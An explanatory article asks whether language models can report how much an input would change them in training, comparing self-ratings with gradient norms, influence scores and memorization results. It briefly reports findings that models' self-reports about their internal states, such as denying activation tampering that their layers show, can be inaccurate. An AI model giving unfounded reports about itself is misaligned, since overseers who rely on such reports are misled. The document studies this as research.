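# Can language models report how important an input is for their own learning?

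## What is being asked, and the terms needed to answer it

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it by running a great deal of writing through it and adjusting the numbers inside it until its predictions get better. The finished model answers questions in ordinary language, including questions about itself, so a user can show it a text and ask it to rate, as a number, how important that text is for its own learning. An engineer with access to the model's internals can calculate what training the same model on that text would change. It is an open question whether the model's rating agrees with the calculation, but the question is narrow enough to test.

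Suppose a model reads three texts. The first is a pancake recipe that appeared in its training data a thousand times in nearly the same words. The second is a news item, newer than the training data, about a town that has elected a mayor named Ilse Brandt. The third is a string of random characters. The model rates from 1 to 10 how much each text would teach it. An experimenter then makes three copies of the model, trains each on a different text and measures how much each copy changes. The question is whether the ratings and the measurements put the texts in the same order.

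Most people would rank the news item first, and a chat model very likely would too. But the model predicts the random string worst, so that string may well come first when the texts are ranked by how much training on them would change the model's weights. The model's rating would then disagree with the measurement, but it wouldn't necessarily be wrong, because "teach" has a sensible meaning that this measurement doesn't capture.

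The number the model gives is a *self-rating*, which is one kind of *self-report*. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) applies the term *self-report* to a model's statements about its own nature, inner workings or behaviour.

Engineers already ask models for scores that look much like self-ratings. *Generative Agents* (2023) describes a simulation of characters run by a language model, which rates each character's memories from 1 to 10, with brushing teeth at the bottom and a break-up near the top. *Interactive Memory Learning for Long-Term Conversations* (2026) still uses this method, with a prompt that describes the model as an expert on human memory and has it rate how valuable a turn of dialogue is for saving to long-term memory. But these scores determine which notes a program keeps in a separate store, not how the model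 itself changes, so a model could do this task very well without any knowledge of its own training.

### How a model learns from a text

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. In *next-token prediction*, the model gives a probability to every possible next token at each point in the text. After "a pinch of" in the recipe, it might give "salt" a probability of 0.99. The *surprisal* of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, the surprisal is about 0.01 for "salt" here and about 6.9 for a token with a probability of one in a thousand. The *loss* on a text is the average surprisal of its tokens. In the news item, most of the words are easy to predict and the surprisal is concentrated on the mayor's name, so one new fact may raise the loss on the whole article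 only slightly. The random string has high surprisal nearly everywhere.

The *parameters* are the adjustable numbers that turn a text into predictions. The smallest GPT-2, an early model, has 124 million of them, and current models have far more. A *training step* first computes the *gradient*, which lists how much a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss. It then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Developers make a general model by repeating this over an enormous body of text. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of chosen texts.

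A prompt is the text a user gives the model to work on. Unlike training, reading a prompt normally changes no parameters. If the prompt includes a news article that names a town's mayor, the model can name the mayor as long as the article stays there, but not in a new conversation without it. So when a model rates how much the article "taught" it, it could be rating how useful the article is in the current conversation, while the experimenter wants to know how much it would learn if it were later trained on the article.

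Reading normally doesn't change a model's parameters, but *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) describes experiments that take gradient steps on a document as the model reads it. Some of the models, including Nemotron-Diffusion-8B, fill in blanked-out tokens instead of predicting the next one. With a step size of 0.01, Nemotron-Diffusion-8B's loss on the first book rose from 9.3 to 41.6. With a step size of 0.0003 and a cap on the size of the gradient, its loss fell by 8 per cent on every book. How much a text changes a model therefore depends on the experimenter's settings as well as on the text, so a fair comparison with self-ratings has to hold those settings fixed.

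Ordinarily, a self-rating is a forecast. Psychologists ask people for a similar forecast, called a "judgment of learning", in which a person studies an item and predicts how well they will remember it later. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models monitor their own performance, cites experiments in which GPT models largely failed at such predictions. The survey does not settle whether newer GPT models or other model families would also fail. The experiments compared predictions with later memory performance, so they are evidence about whether a model can predict remembering, but not about its gradients.

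### Three meanings of "important for learning"

The simplest meaning of importance is how much training on an input changes the model's parameters. The usual measure is the *gradient norm*, the size of the gradient for that input. *Through the telecom lens* (2025) defines a training example's importance as its gradient norm averaged over all passes through the data, and keeps the highest-scoring examples for training.

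Importance in this sense depends on the model as well as the text. *Sample-Adaptive Zeroth-Order Post-Training* (2026) tracks it while a model called RoBERTa-large learns to classify short phrases. The gradient norm for "smug grin", which the model kept getting wrong, rose from 2.9 to 11.2 times the average. The norm for "A great cast", which it got right throughout, stayed low. The words and correct labels stayed the same, so the rise came from changes in the model. Similarly, the pancake recipe may have mattered a good deal the first time the model trained on it, so a self-rating has to be about the model as it is now.

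Someone else might care about *whether the model retains this text*. We can test this by checking whether the model predicts the text better after training on it. The *one-step loss change*, the drop in loss on a text after a single training step on it, measures the immediate gain. Measuring the loss again later shows whether the gain lasts. Even if it does, the model may not be able to use what the text says. *Retrievable Gradients* (2026), which develops a way to store documents' gradients and apply them when a question comes up, notes that a raw gradient mainly helps a model reproduce a document's wording. After a training step on the news item, the model might complete the item's sentences more accurately but still fail when a user asks who runs the town.

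That failure concerns *how behaviour on other inputs changes*, which is probably what most people mean by learning. An *influence score* estimates how training on one example changes the model's loss on another. TracIn, which *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) describes, does this by measuring how closely the gradients of the two examples line up. LESS, a later method for choosing fine-tuning data, compares only the gradients' directions and ignores their sizes, because otherwise long answers would dominate through gradient norm. LESS therefore discards the quantity that *Through the telecom lens* treats as importance, so a self-rating could hardly match both measures.

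In practice, too, an input can be important in one of these senses and not in another. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, tested inputs similar to the three texts above. They trained 32 small GPT-2 models from scratch, in four groups of eight. In three of the groups, they replaced one of the 256 rows of training text in the batch at step 200 of 9,536. The new row contained a short passage about a real person in one group, a similar passage about an invented person in another, and random keyboard characters in the third. The fourth group, the twins, trained without the replacement. All four groups used the same eight random starting points, so each altered model was identical to its twin up to that step.

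The row with random characters had the largest gradient norm, about 14 per cent above the other two. Fifty steps later, models that had trained on one of the fluent passages predicted it better than models that had trained on the other. The gain was 0.039 nats for the passage about the invented person and 0.044 for the one about the real person, or roughly 4 per cent more probability per token. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect the gain for either passage.

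The parameters, by contrast, moved further apart. Fifty steps after the replacement, the models with the invented-person passage were at a distance of 1.4 from their twins; by the end the distance was 237. Averaged over all the altered models, the final distance was 44 per cent of the distance between two twins from different random starts. It was nearly the same for all three passages, including the random characters. The models' loss on text they had never seen did not differ detectably between the two fluent passages. Speck and Shepard conclude that distance between parameters is a misleading guide to how much an example changed a model's behaviour. Their figures support this, since a tiny early difference grows over thousands of further steps whatever the row contained.

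The experiment is an imperfect stand-in for the three texts. The real person appears only four times in the training data, so that passage is very different from a recipe the model has seen a thousand times. Speck and Shepard also chose the two fluent passages to have nearly equal effects on the gradient, so the similarity of those effects is not a finding. The experiment used only one passage of each kind and one model size. It also collected no ratings from the models, so it tests only how the measures of learning relate to each other. Its results on that point show that anyone who reports that self-ratings match "learning" has to say which measure they used and when they took it.

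### Input saliency

Importance for learning is different from *input saliency*, which is how much each part of a prompt affects the current answer. The two are easy to confuse because engineers often compute saliency with gradients too. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025), for example, scores a token's importance by taking the gradient of the model's output score with respect to the numbers that represent that token. This gradient measures how the answer would shift if the input changed slightly and the parameters stayed fixed, whereas the gradient used for learning measures how the loss would shift if the parameters changed slightly and the input stayed fixed.

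If a user pastes in the pancake recipe and asks how long to fry each side, the words "two minutes" have high saliency. But training on those words might barely change the model, since it could already recite them.

Salience can also have its everyday meaning of what matters most in a text. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) infers it from what 13 models keep when they have to write shorter summaries. The models were highly consistent about what they kept, but they could not report this pattern through introspection. The result is discouraging for self-reports about importance in general, but it does not address what a model would learn.

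### Comparing two orderings

A rating from 1 to 10 and a gradient norm have different units, so it is natural to compare how they order the inputs. *Rank correlation* measures how well two orderings agree. It is 1 when they are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. If a model ranks four texts A, B, C, D from most to least important and the gradient norms rank them A, B, D, C, then Spearman's coefficient, the most common version of rank correlation, is 0.8.

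Three texts are far too few for a real test. A random ordering of three items matches any given ordering one time in six.

### Why the answer matters

Researchers and companies already use self-reports as evidence about models. The September 2026 system card (a report on tests before release) for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a welfare assessment. Automated interviewers asked the model to rate its sentiment about potentially troubling aspects of its situation from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral. The mean rating was 4.4, and the model's views were highly consistent across repeated interviews. The concern it expressed most often was whether its self-reports are valid, since it may answer positively only because it was trained to. The consistency of its answers doesn't settle this, because training could make them consistent whether or not they are true. There is also no agreed measure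 that could show whether the correct rating was instead 3 or 6.

*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) points out that self-report is the easiest kind of evidence to collect, so people are likely to expect too much of it. It argues that a machine's self-report counts as evidence only if it is about the machine that produces it and is connected to the state it reports. Comșa and Shanahan give an example that fails the second condition. They asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 to write a poem about elephants and describe how it wrote the poem. The description included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model had no means of doing. The claim most likely came from the many accounts by human writers in its training data.

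An engineer with access to a model's parameters can calculate the gradient for any text without asking the model anything, then check the model's self-report against it. If a model rates the recipe 9 and the random string 1, but the random string has the larger gradient norm, the ratings are wrong as reports of gradient norm, however reasonable they sound. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) tested a related kind of self-report by asking eight models whether someone had altered their internal computation. None did better than chance. The paper concludes that oversight based on a model's self-reports needs to be validated in a similar way, against an internal reference.

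A model's report could match an input's importance for its learning through general knowledge alone, since anyone can guess that a familiar recipe has little to teach a model. A match therefore wouldn't by itself show *privileged access*, which is knowledge a model has of itself that an outside observer with the same text lacks.

No one appears to have published a comparison of a model's self-ratings with its own parameter gradients. *What does a gradient feel like?* (Africa, 2026) comes closest, proposing to train a model to describe a gradient in words, but it reports no results. It would use the gradient with respect to the model's internal activity at a single layer, because the parameter gradient is far too large to feed into the model.

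## How gradients measure what a model learns from an input

Every gradient measure starts from the *error* at the model's output, which is the model's prediction minus a perfect prediction. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens and gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the first token comes next, a perfect prediction would have been 1, 0 and 0, so the error is −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The first number is negative because the model gave that token too little probability, and the others are positive because it gave those tokens too much.

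### From the error to the gradient

The subtraction follows from the definition of surprisal. A model first computes a raw score for each token, called a *logit*. To get probabilities, it exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their total. The surprisal of the correct token is therefore the logarithm of that total minus the correct token's logit. A small increase in any logit raises the logarithm at a rate equal to that token's probability. If the token is the correct one, the increase also lowers the surprisal directly, at a rate of 1. For token i, then,

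∂L/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − yᵢ

where L is the loss, zᵢ the logit, pᵢ the probability, and yᵢ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest. *Memory Dial* (2026), which develops a way to make a language model memorize more or less of its training data, uses this formula to work out which examples its method reinforces.

The length of the error is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It depends on which token turns out to be correct:

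| Correct token | Its probability | Surprisal (nats) | Error | Length of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 0.36 | −0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.37 |
| Second | 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.7, −0.8, 0.1 | 1.07 |
| Third | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.7, 0.2, −0.9 | 1.16 |

Both quantities rise as the correct token becomes less probable, but at different rates. Between the second row and the third, surprisal grows by 43 per cent and the error's length by only 8 per cent. Surprisal has no upper limit, whereas the error's length cannot exceed the square root of 2, about 1.41. The error also depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the wrong tokens, so a confident mistake produces a larger error than an uncertain one with the same surprisal. For example, if the correct token has a probability of 0.1, the surprisal is 2.30. The error's length is 1.27 if a single wrong token has the other 0.9, and 0.90 if 900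 wrong tokens share it equally.

The gradient also depends on the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. The last layer multiplies a list of activations by a table of parameters to produce the logits. The gradient for each parameter in the table is the error at its output times the activation at its input. With activations of 2 and 1, and the first token correct, the six parameters of this tiny layer have gradients of −0.6, −0.3, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. The gradient norm, their overall size, is the length of the error times the length of the activations, or 0.84. For each earlier layer, backpropagation computes an error from the one in the layer above, and the gradient is again that error times the layer's own activations.

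Gradient norm therefore tends to rise with surprisal, but it also depends on the activations. If the third token had been correct but the activations had been only 0.5 and 0.25, the norm would have been 0.65, which is smaller than 0.84 even though the surprisal is more than six times as large. In a longer text, the gradients from different tokens also add up or partly cancel, depending on their directions.

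### Four measures

In the formulas below, x is the text the model trains on, x′ is another text, g is the gradient, θ stands for all the parameters, and η is the *learning rate*, which sets the size of a training step.

| Measure | Formula | Kind of importance |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | ‖g(x)‖ | How much training changes the parameters |
| One-step loss change | L(θ; x) − L(θ − ηg(x); x) | Whether the model retains the text |
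| Gradient dot product | g(x) · g(x′) | How behaviour on another input changes |
| Influence function | −g(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(x′) | How behaviour on another input changes, given the rest of the training data |

A plain training step with learning rate η moves the parameters by a distance of η times the gradient norm. If the step is small enough, the loss on the text falls by about η times the square of the norm, so gradient norm and one-step loss change must rank texts almost identically. The rankings can differ when the step is large enough for the curvature of the loss surface to matter, as in the experiment where too large a step made the loss on a book rise instead of fall. They can also differ if the experimenter divides the drop in loss by the starting loss. A drop from 0.05 to 0.03 is a tenth the size of a drop from 4.0 to 3.8, but it is 40 per cent of the starting loss, compared with 5 per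 cent for the larger drop.

The same reasoning extends to a second text, x′, through the dot product of the two gradients, which multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. A step on x lowers the loss on x′ by about η times this dot product. Within a single layer, the dot product equals the product of two others, one between the errors and one between the activations. Suppose two news items open with the same words, so both give activations of 2 and 1, but one continues with the first token of the example and the other with the third. The dot product is −0.26 for the errors and 5 for the activations, so the gradients' dot product is −1.3. Because it is negative, training on one item makes the model worse at predicting the other. TracIn, the influence method described earlier, adds up such dot products over several saved stages of training, weighting each by the learning rate at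 that stage.

A dot product doesn't account for the rest of the training data, which also constrains the parameters. The influence function corrects for this with the *Hessian*, H, a table of how quickly each entry of the gradient changes with each parameter. Suppose a model has two parameters, the loss curves 100 times more steeply along the first than the second, and two texts each have the gradient (1, 1). Each parameter contributes half of their dot product. After division by the curvature, the first contributes only about 1 per cent, because changing it would raise the loss on the other data much more.

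The full Hessian is far too large to compute, with about 15 million billion entries for the smallest GPT-2. *ZOIF* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the scores without building the Hessian, using only forward runs of the model. The paper warns that under the usual sign convention a *negative* score marks a helpful example, whereas in TracIn a positive score does. It also warns that the classical interpretation assumes training has settled at a point where the average gradient is zero. He and colleagues skip the extra training that would bring a model closer to such a point, and treat their scores as a local approximation.

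All four measures substitute for an experiment that usually takes too much compute to run. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) defines the *memorization score* as the probability that a model gets an example right after training with it, minus the probability after training without it. Estimating this score requires retraining the model from scratch for every example removed.

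### Length, averaging and the optimiser

If the loss is the sum of the tokens' surprisals, longer texts tend to have larger gradients because they contribute more prediction errors. Averaging the surprisals instead can reverse this. Suppose every token contributes a gradient of length 1 and the directions are unrelated. The average gradient then has a length of 0.2 over 25 tokens and 0.1 over 100 tokens. The longer text appears half as important per step, though it contains four times as much to learn. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* cites work showing that influence magnitudes track answer length even in LESS, which ignores the gradients' sizes. A test of self-ratings is therefore much easier to interpret if all the texts have the same number of tokens.

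Even when inputs are the same length, a large gradient can come from uninformative tokens. *Meta-Learning Online Adaptation of Language Models* (Hu, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a slightly outdated model reading that the UK prime minister is Rishi Sunak, followed by a sentence that begins with "Reports". Sunak was already a well-known politician, so "Rishi" may be fairly probable. The first word of a new sentence is always hard to predict, so "Reports" produces a larger gradient even though it teaches the model nothing about the world.

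Hu and colleagues proposed learning how much weight each token should have. A small model reads a document and assigns the weights, and a second model takes one training step on the weighted loss. The second model then answers a question about the document, and the weighting model is trained to assign weights that make the correct answer more probable. A penalty limits how much the step changes predictions on unrelated text. On streams of news and Wikipedia articles, ordinary fine-tuning barely improved the answers, while the learned weights helped substantially. The weights also worked for GPT-J-6B, a much larger model than the one used to learn them. Hu and colleagues suspected that a token's importance depends mostly on the text, which would mean that judging it well requires little knowledge of the particular model being trained.

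The *optimiser*, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, matters at least as much as length. The calculations above assume stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which subtracts the gradient times the learning rate. Developers nearly always train language models with Adam or a close relative. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and another, v, of their squares. It then moves the parameter by

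η · m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Parameters with a history of large gradients thus take proportionally smaller steps.

Suppose the experimenter starts Adam afresh on each copy of the model, with both averages at zero, and takes one step on the recipe, the news item or the random string. Then m is a fixed fraction of the gradient and √v is a fixed fraction of the gradient's absolute value, so their ratio is the same for every parameter apart from its sign. Unless a gradient is small enough for ε to matter, every parameter moves the same distance, and all three texts change the model by nearly the same total amount. Gradient norm would then be useless for judging how far the parameters moved.

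The choice of optimiser also affects which examples are valuable. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, estimated how much each training example contributed to a model's performance by retraining on random subsets of the data, once with SGD and once with Adam. The two sets of values had a correlation of only 0.06. Some of that disagreement could be noise, since even two sets of estimates from the same optimiser wouldn't match perfectly. But the optimiser's update rule matters too. Estimates based on SGD's rule had a correlation with the true contributions under Adam of 0.11 in one comparison and 0.74 in another, while estimates based on Adam's rule had a correlation above 0.99.

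### How well the measures predict retention

The most direct evidence comes from *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith, November 2026), which tested whether measurements on a model before fine-tuning could predict which texts it would memorize during fine-tuning. Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned models from three families (Pythia, Qwen and Llama) on six kinds of text, including emails, books, computer code and chatbot conversations. Each run made one pass through a million sequences of 128 tokens. A sequence counted as memorized if the model, given its first 50 tokens, reproduced the next 50 exactly. The researchers excluded sequences the model could already complete before fine-tuning.

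For each sequence, they measured how well a standard program could compress it, its surprisal, how unevenly that surprisal was spread, its gradient norm, and how much one trial training step on it changed the loss. They discarded each trial step before measuring the next sequence. All the loss measurements used the same 50-token continuation, so differences in length could not affect them. They then trained a classifier on one fine-tuning run to make a prediction from these measurements.

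The score was the *AUC*, the chance that the classifier ranks a random memorized sequence above a random unmemorized one. Guessing scores 0.5. For the Pythia model, compressibility alone scored between 0.60 and 0.78, depending on the kind of text. The gradient measures, taken before any training, scored between 0.82 and 0.999, even though they used a plain SGD step and the fine-tuning used a version of Adam. However, surprisal and its spread scored between 0.87 and 0.995 and did better than the gradient measures on the chatbot conversations. The classifier was also trained on examples of memorization, so its AUC doesn't show that ranking sequences by gradient norm alone would predict retention.

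The sequences that the model memorized word for word already had lower surprisal, on average, than the others, and their loss fell by a larger fraction after one step. On this measure, the random string would probably come last, since it had the highest surprisal of the three texts.

Borkar and colleagues sorted memorized sequences into four groups. One group started with a loss below 0.1, so the model had almost learned those sequences already. They sorted the rest by how much the loss dropped after one step, compared with other sequences that had a similar starting loss. A drop in the top quarter counted as fast, one in the bottom quarter as slow, and anything between as moderate. For code, mathematics, books and general web pages, between 39 and 78 per cent of memorized sequences had a fast drop, compared with the 25 per cent expected if speed made no difference. Only 1 to 10 per cent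 had a slow drop. In the chatbot conversations, 25 to 28 per cent had a fast drop, so a fast drop was almost useless for predicting memorization there.

A sequence's starting loss and how quickly that loss falls depend on what the model has seen before. Borkar and colleagues counted how often runs of eight tokens from each sequence occurred in Pythia's original training data. For computer code, the median count was 97,500 for sequences with a low starting loss, 637 for those whose loss fell quickly, 223 for those whose loss fell at a moderate speed, and 114 for those whose loss fell slowly.

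But how quickly a model starts to learn a sequence doesn't determine whether it will memorize it. Among mathematical texts with a fast drop in loss, the memorized ones shared a median of 4,700 such runs with the rest of the fine-tuning data, while unmemorized ones with nearly the same starting loss and the same drop shared 35. When the researchers kept duplicates in the data, compressibility and the number of copies predicted memorization of the chatbot conversations with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.77 for the gradient measures. A single text contains no information about how many copies of it the developer will use in training, so neither a model reading that text nor a gradient calculated from it can account for that number. A self-rating could therefore describe the gradient perfectly and still predict memorization poorly.

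Retention is also a poor guide to how much a text helps the model more generally. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen again without the 10 per cent of sequences that their classifier ranked as most likely to be memorized. The share of mathematical sequences it memorized fell from 0.86 to 0.01 per cent, but its accuracy on five standard tests changed by at most 1.7 percentage points, so the removed sequences had contributed very little to its performance on those tests.

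Other research uses "memorization" for nearly the opposite kind of example. In *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients* (ICLR 2026), Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues study examples with a high memorization score, meaning that a model gets them right only if it trained on them. They find that models learn such examples late. This doesn't contradict Borkar and colleagues, because a model can recite text that has a low memorization score. For example, a model will recite a licence notice that appears in thousands of files, even if one copy is removed from the training data. Calculating the score directly requires retraining the model, so Ravikumar and colleagues instead add up the gradient of the loss over training. The sum correlates highly with the memorization score and is good at finding mislabelled examples. But their gradient is with respect to the input, as in input saliency,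 so the result supports a related measure and not the parameter gradient.

Abdelghafar, Aliakbarpour and Jermaine (2025), in *Auditing Information Disclosure During LLM-Scale Gradient Descent Using Gradient Uniqueness*, do use parameter gradients. They measure how far a text's gradient stands out from those of the other training texts:

gᵀ S⁻¹ g

Here S summarizes the directions and sizes of the other gradients. The formula resembles the one for a text's influence on itself, with S in place of the Hessian. A text with a large gradient scores low if many other texts push the parameters the same way, because it is then hard to tell from the finished model whether this text was in the data.

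The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on 200 well-known facts and 200 absurd claims, such as that spaghetti grows on underwater vines. The absurd claims tended to have higher uniqueness scores. The researchers then gave the model the first 12 tokens of a sentence and checked whether it completed the rest exactly. It did so for all of the 20 sentences with the highest uniqueness and 35 of the top 40, compared with 5 and 9 in two random samples of 20. Some of this difference could be predicted without gradients, since the model completed absurd sentences about four times as often as true ones and anyone can tell the two apart. Uniqueness still improved the prediction, because the model often failed to complete absurd sentences chosen at random.

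Here the model was more likely to remember surprising sentences, whereas Borkar and colleagues found that memorized text was less surprising than the rest. The training was very different, with 400 short sentences in one case and a single pass through a million sequences in the other, so we shouldn't assume that either pattern holds for all training.

### Large gradients that teach nothing general

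The random string is the clearest example of an input with a large gradient that teaches the model little. Its surprisal is high, so the model makes a large error at nearly every position and the gradient norm is high. By the approximation above, a small training step on the string should also lower the loss on that string considerably. But no other text continues in the same way, so most of the string's gradient has little in common with the gradients of other texts. At most, the model learns to recognize gibberish and spread its probabilities widely when reading it.

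We can think of a text's gradient as a part shared with other texts plus noise specific to that text. Suppose the news item's gradient has a shared part of length 1 and noise of length 2 at right angles to it, so its norm is about 2.2. The random string's gradient has no shared part and noise of length 5, so its norm is 5. The string then ranks first by norm but last by how well its gradient matches the shared direction.

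*Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested this distinction in real training. At each step, the researchers drew 128 examples and trained on a chosen half. Choosing the examples with the largest gradient norms was no better than choosing at random. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 52.7 per cent on four tasks with the first method and 52.6 with the second, while training on all 128 gave 54.2. Scoring each example by how well its gradient agreed with those of the other 127, allowing for noise and overlap, gave 56.5. Scaling the gradients as Adam does accounted for 0.8 points of that result.

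In another test, they replaced a fifth of the answers with answers to different questions. Choosing the examples with the highest loss raised the share of wrong answers to 43.6 per cent, while the agreement method lowered it to 3.6 per cent. If a model gave examples with mismatched answers low ratings for learning, its ratings would conflict with loss and probably with gradient norm, but they would be a better guide to what to train on.

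### Form and content

Comparing gradients between texts also has a weakness. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* tests whether similar gradients indicate similar content. The researchers took questions from five benchmarks on subjects such as trivia, mathematics and code, and wrote each set in seven answer formats, including true or false, multiple choice and JSON, a structured data format. They then compared the directions of the answers' gradients using a cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, and corrected for the noise within each set.

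*Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* reports a cosine similarity near 0.4 between gradients from different benchmarks in the same kind of format, but near zero between gradients from the same benchmark in different kinds of format. The pattern held across four model families, from 1 to 13 billion parameters, and from early training to the finished chat model. It also appeared in the training examples that LESS had chosen in earlier work. When the target was a multiple-choice test, LESS picked examples with letter answers 3.7 times as often as their share of the pool would predict.

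This is a serious problem for treating gradient similarity as evidence of shared knowledge. If the same holds for single facts, a news item about Ilse Brandt could have almost no measured influence on a true-or-false question about her, while any other true-or-false item could have a large measured influence on an unrelated question in that format. The experiment is limited, though, because all the questions are in English, the gradients cover only the answers, and many answers are a single word or letter, which leaves little room for content. The researchers also accept that training on matching formats often improves test scores, so gradient similarity may predict a real effect even if shared knowledge isn't the cause.

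*Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) finds that small changes in wording or layout can produce highly inconsistent gradient scores for the same content. It addresses this by using only the layers whose gradients stay stable under such changes, and combining them with a separate representation of the text's meaning. An experimenter who compared a model's self-ratings with the unstable scores would penalize the model for giving both versions of a text the same rating.

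Influence estimates can also fail to identify the examples behind a behaviour. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tried to remove behaviours such as bold formatting from a model by finding the responsible training examples, deleting them and retraining. They used gradient-based methods, including an approximate influence function called EKFAC, as well as ratings by language models. No method beat random deletion on most of the behaviours. Since very different methods all failed, the behaviours may not depend on a small set of examples. But the result is a reason not to treat a high influence score as proof that an example matters.

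### When the yardstick is wrong

If a gradient measure has a correlation of 0.3 with how much a model retains from an input, a self-rating that tracked retention perfectly would also have a correlation of only 0.3 with that measure. An experimenter who saw only this figure might wrongly conclude that the model knows little about its own learning, when the correlation is low because the gradient measure tracks retention poorly.

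To find out what a model learns from an input, we can train it and measure how it changes. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* proposes further training of the finished model, averaged over repeated runs, as the gold standard for measuring how sensitive the model is to an example, and shows that existing gradient methods all approximate this. The experiment is feasible for a small model and a few hundred short texts. It could show whether a rating that disagrees with the gradient norm is still right about what the model learned.

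## What a model could know about its own gradient

When a user asks a model how much it would learn from a text, the model has to answer before it is trained on that text. Nobody has computed the gradient yet, and perhaps nobody ever will. This is a good reason to doubt that the model can report its gradient, but not a decisive one, because the model already has some of the quantities that determine the gradient.

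### The forward pass and the backward pass

A language model processes a text layer by layer, from first to last. This *forward pass* ends with a prediction of the next token. A training step adds a *backward pass*, which starts from the error in that prediction and goes through the layers in reverse order, computing the error signals that the gradient depends on.

The model makes its prediction before the error signals exist. Suppose a developer runs the same training step on two computers, and one crashes just after the forward pass. Both copies of the model did exactly the same calculation up to the crash, so neither could have contained any trace of whether a backward pass would follow. A model might guess from the look of a text that it is in training, but it would be inferring this from the text, not observing its gradient.

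The rating is also predicted text. A model writes "7" because its training made "7" a probable continuation of the question. Developers first train a model to predict existing writing and then to give answers that score well with human or automated judges. Neither stage normally compares a self-rating with a gradient. A model could therefore contain an accurate internal signal of how much a text would change it and still give an unrelated rating. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap for another internal state. A Qwen model usually denied that anyone had tampered with its activations, even when its intermediate layers contained a clear sign of the tampering.

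### What the model has while it reads

Suppose the news item contains the words "the new mayor is Ilse", and after "is" the model gives "Ilse" a probability of one in ten thousand. A chat model predicts the next token at every position in a prompt, although it uses only the last prediction to start its reply. At the position after "is", the model receives "Ilse" as input. It can also look up activations from the position where it made the prediction, through *attention*, the mechanism that lets a model use information from earlier positions. Surprisal depends only on the prediction and the correct token, so the model could in principle register, one position late, that the name was surprising.

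Attention cannot look up the finished prediction, however. In a standard *transformer*, the design behind most language models, attention in each layer can read only what that same layer received at earlier positions, and the finished prediction appears after the last layer. But intermediate layers contain a rough version of it. Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024) note in *Backward Lens* that the *logit lens*, a method that turns an intermediate layer's activations into a prediction, shows the output building up gradually. A later position might therefore be able to compare the correct token with this rough prediction.

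The same two ingredients also determine the first error signal that the backward pass sends down from the output. Katz and colleagues show that this signal is a weighted sum of *embeddings*, the vectors that represent tokens. The weights are the entries of the error at the output, such as −0.9999 for "Ilse". Connections in the transformer that skip over layers carry this signal to every layer below.

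But each layer also receives error signals that have come through the layers above it, and these signals depend on the parameters of those layers. To compute the signals, the model would have to run its upper layers in reverse, which an ordinary forward pass doesn't do.

However, a self-rating needs only one number, not a value for every parameter. Gradient norm tends to rise with surprisal, so a model that had access only to its surprisal could still correctly rank many texts of equal length by gradient norm.

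### Is reading an example like training on it?

A more ambitious argument for access starts from *in-context learning*, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. If a model does this by carrying out gradient descent as it processes the prompt, it may already compute something like the effect of training on each example. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that a simplified attention layer can carry out gradient descent in this way.

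Suppose a prompt gives two examples of a rule, 1 → 3 and 2 → 6, and then asks for the output for 3. One way to find it is to train a tiny model, y = wx, whose only parameter is w. If w starts at 0 and the loss is half the average squared error, the gradient is −(3 × 1 + 6 × 2)/2 = −7.5. A training step with a learning rate of 0.4 raises w to 3, so the model predicts 9.

An attention layer can compute 9 without training anything. For each token, it computes a *key*, a *value* and a *query*. It takes the dot product of the current token's query with each earlier token's key, then adds up the earlier tokens' values, weighted by those dot products. If each example's key is its input, its value is its output, and the query is the new input, 3, then the first example contributes 3 × (1 × 3) = 9 and the second contributes 6 × (2 × 3) = 36. Multiplying the total by the learning rate and dividing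 by the number of examples gives 45 × 0.4 / 2 = 9.

The two methods agree for any examples, because both compute

ŷ = (η/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the input and output of example i, N is the number of examples, x is the new input and ŷ is the prediction. The training step adds up the examples first and then multiplies by the new input. Attention multiplies first and adds afterwards. If w starts somewhere other than 0, the values have to hold the error on each example instead of its output.

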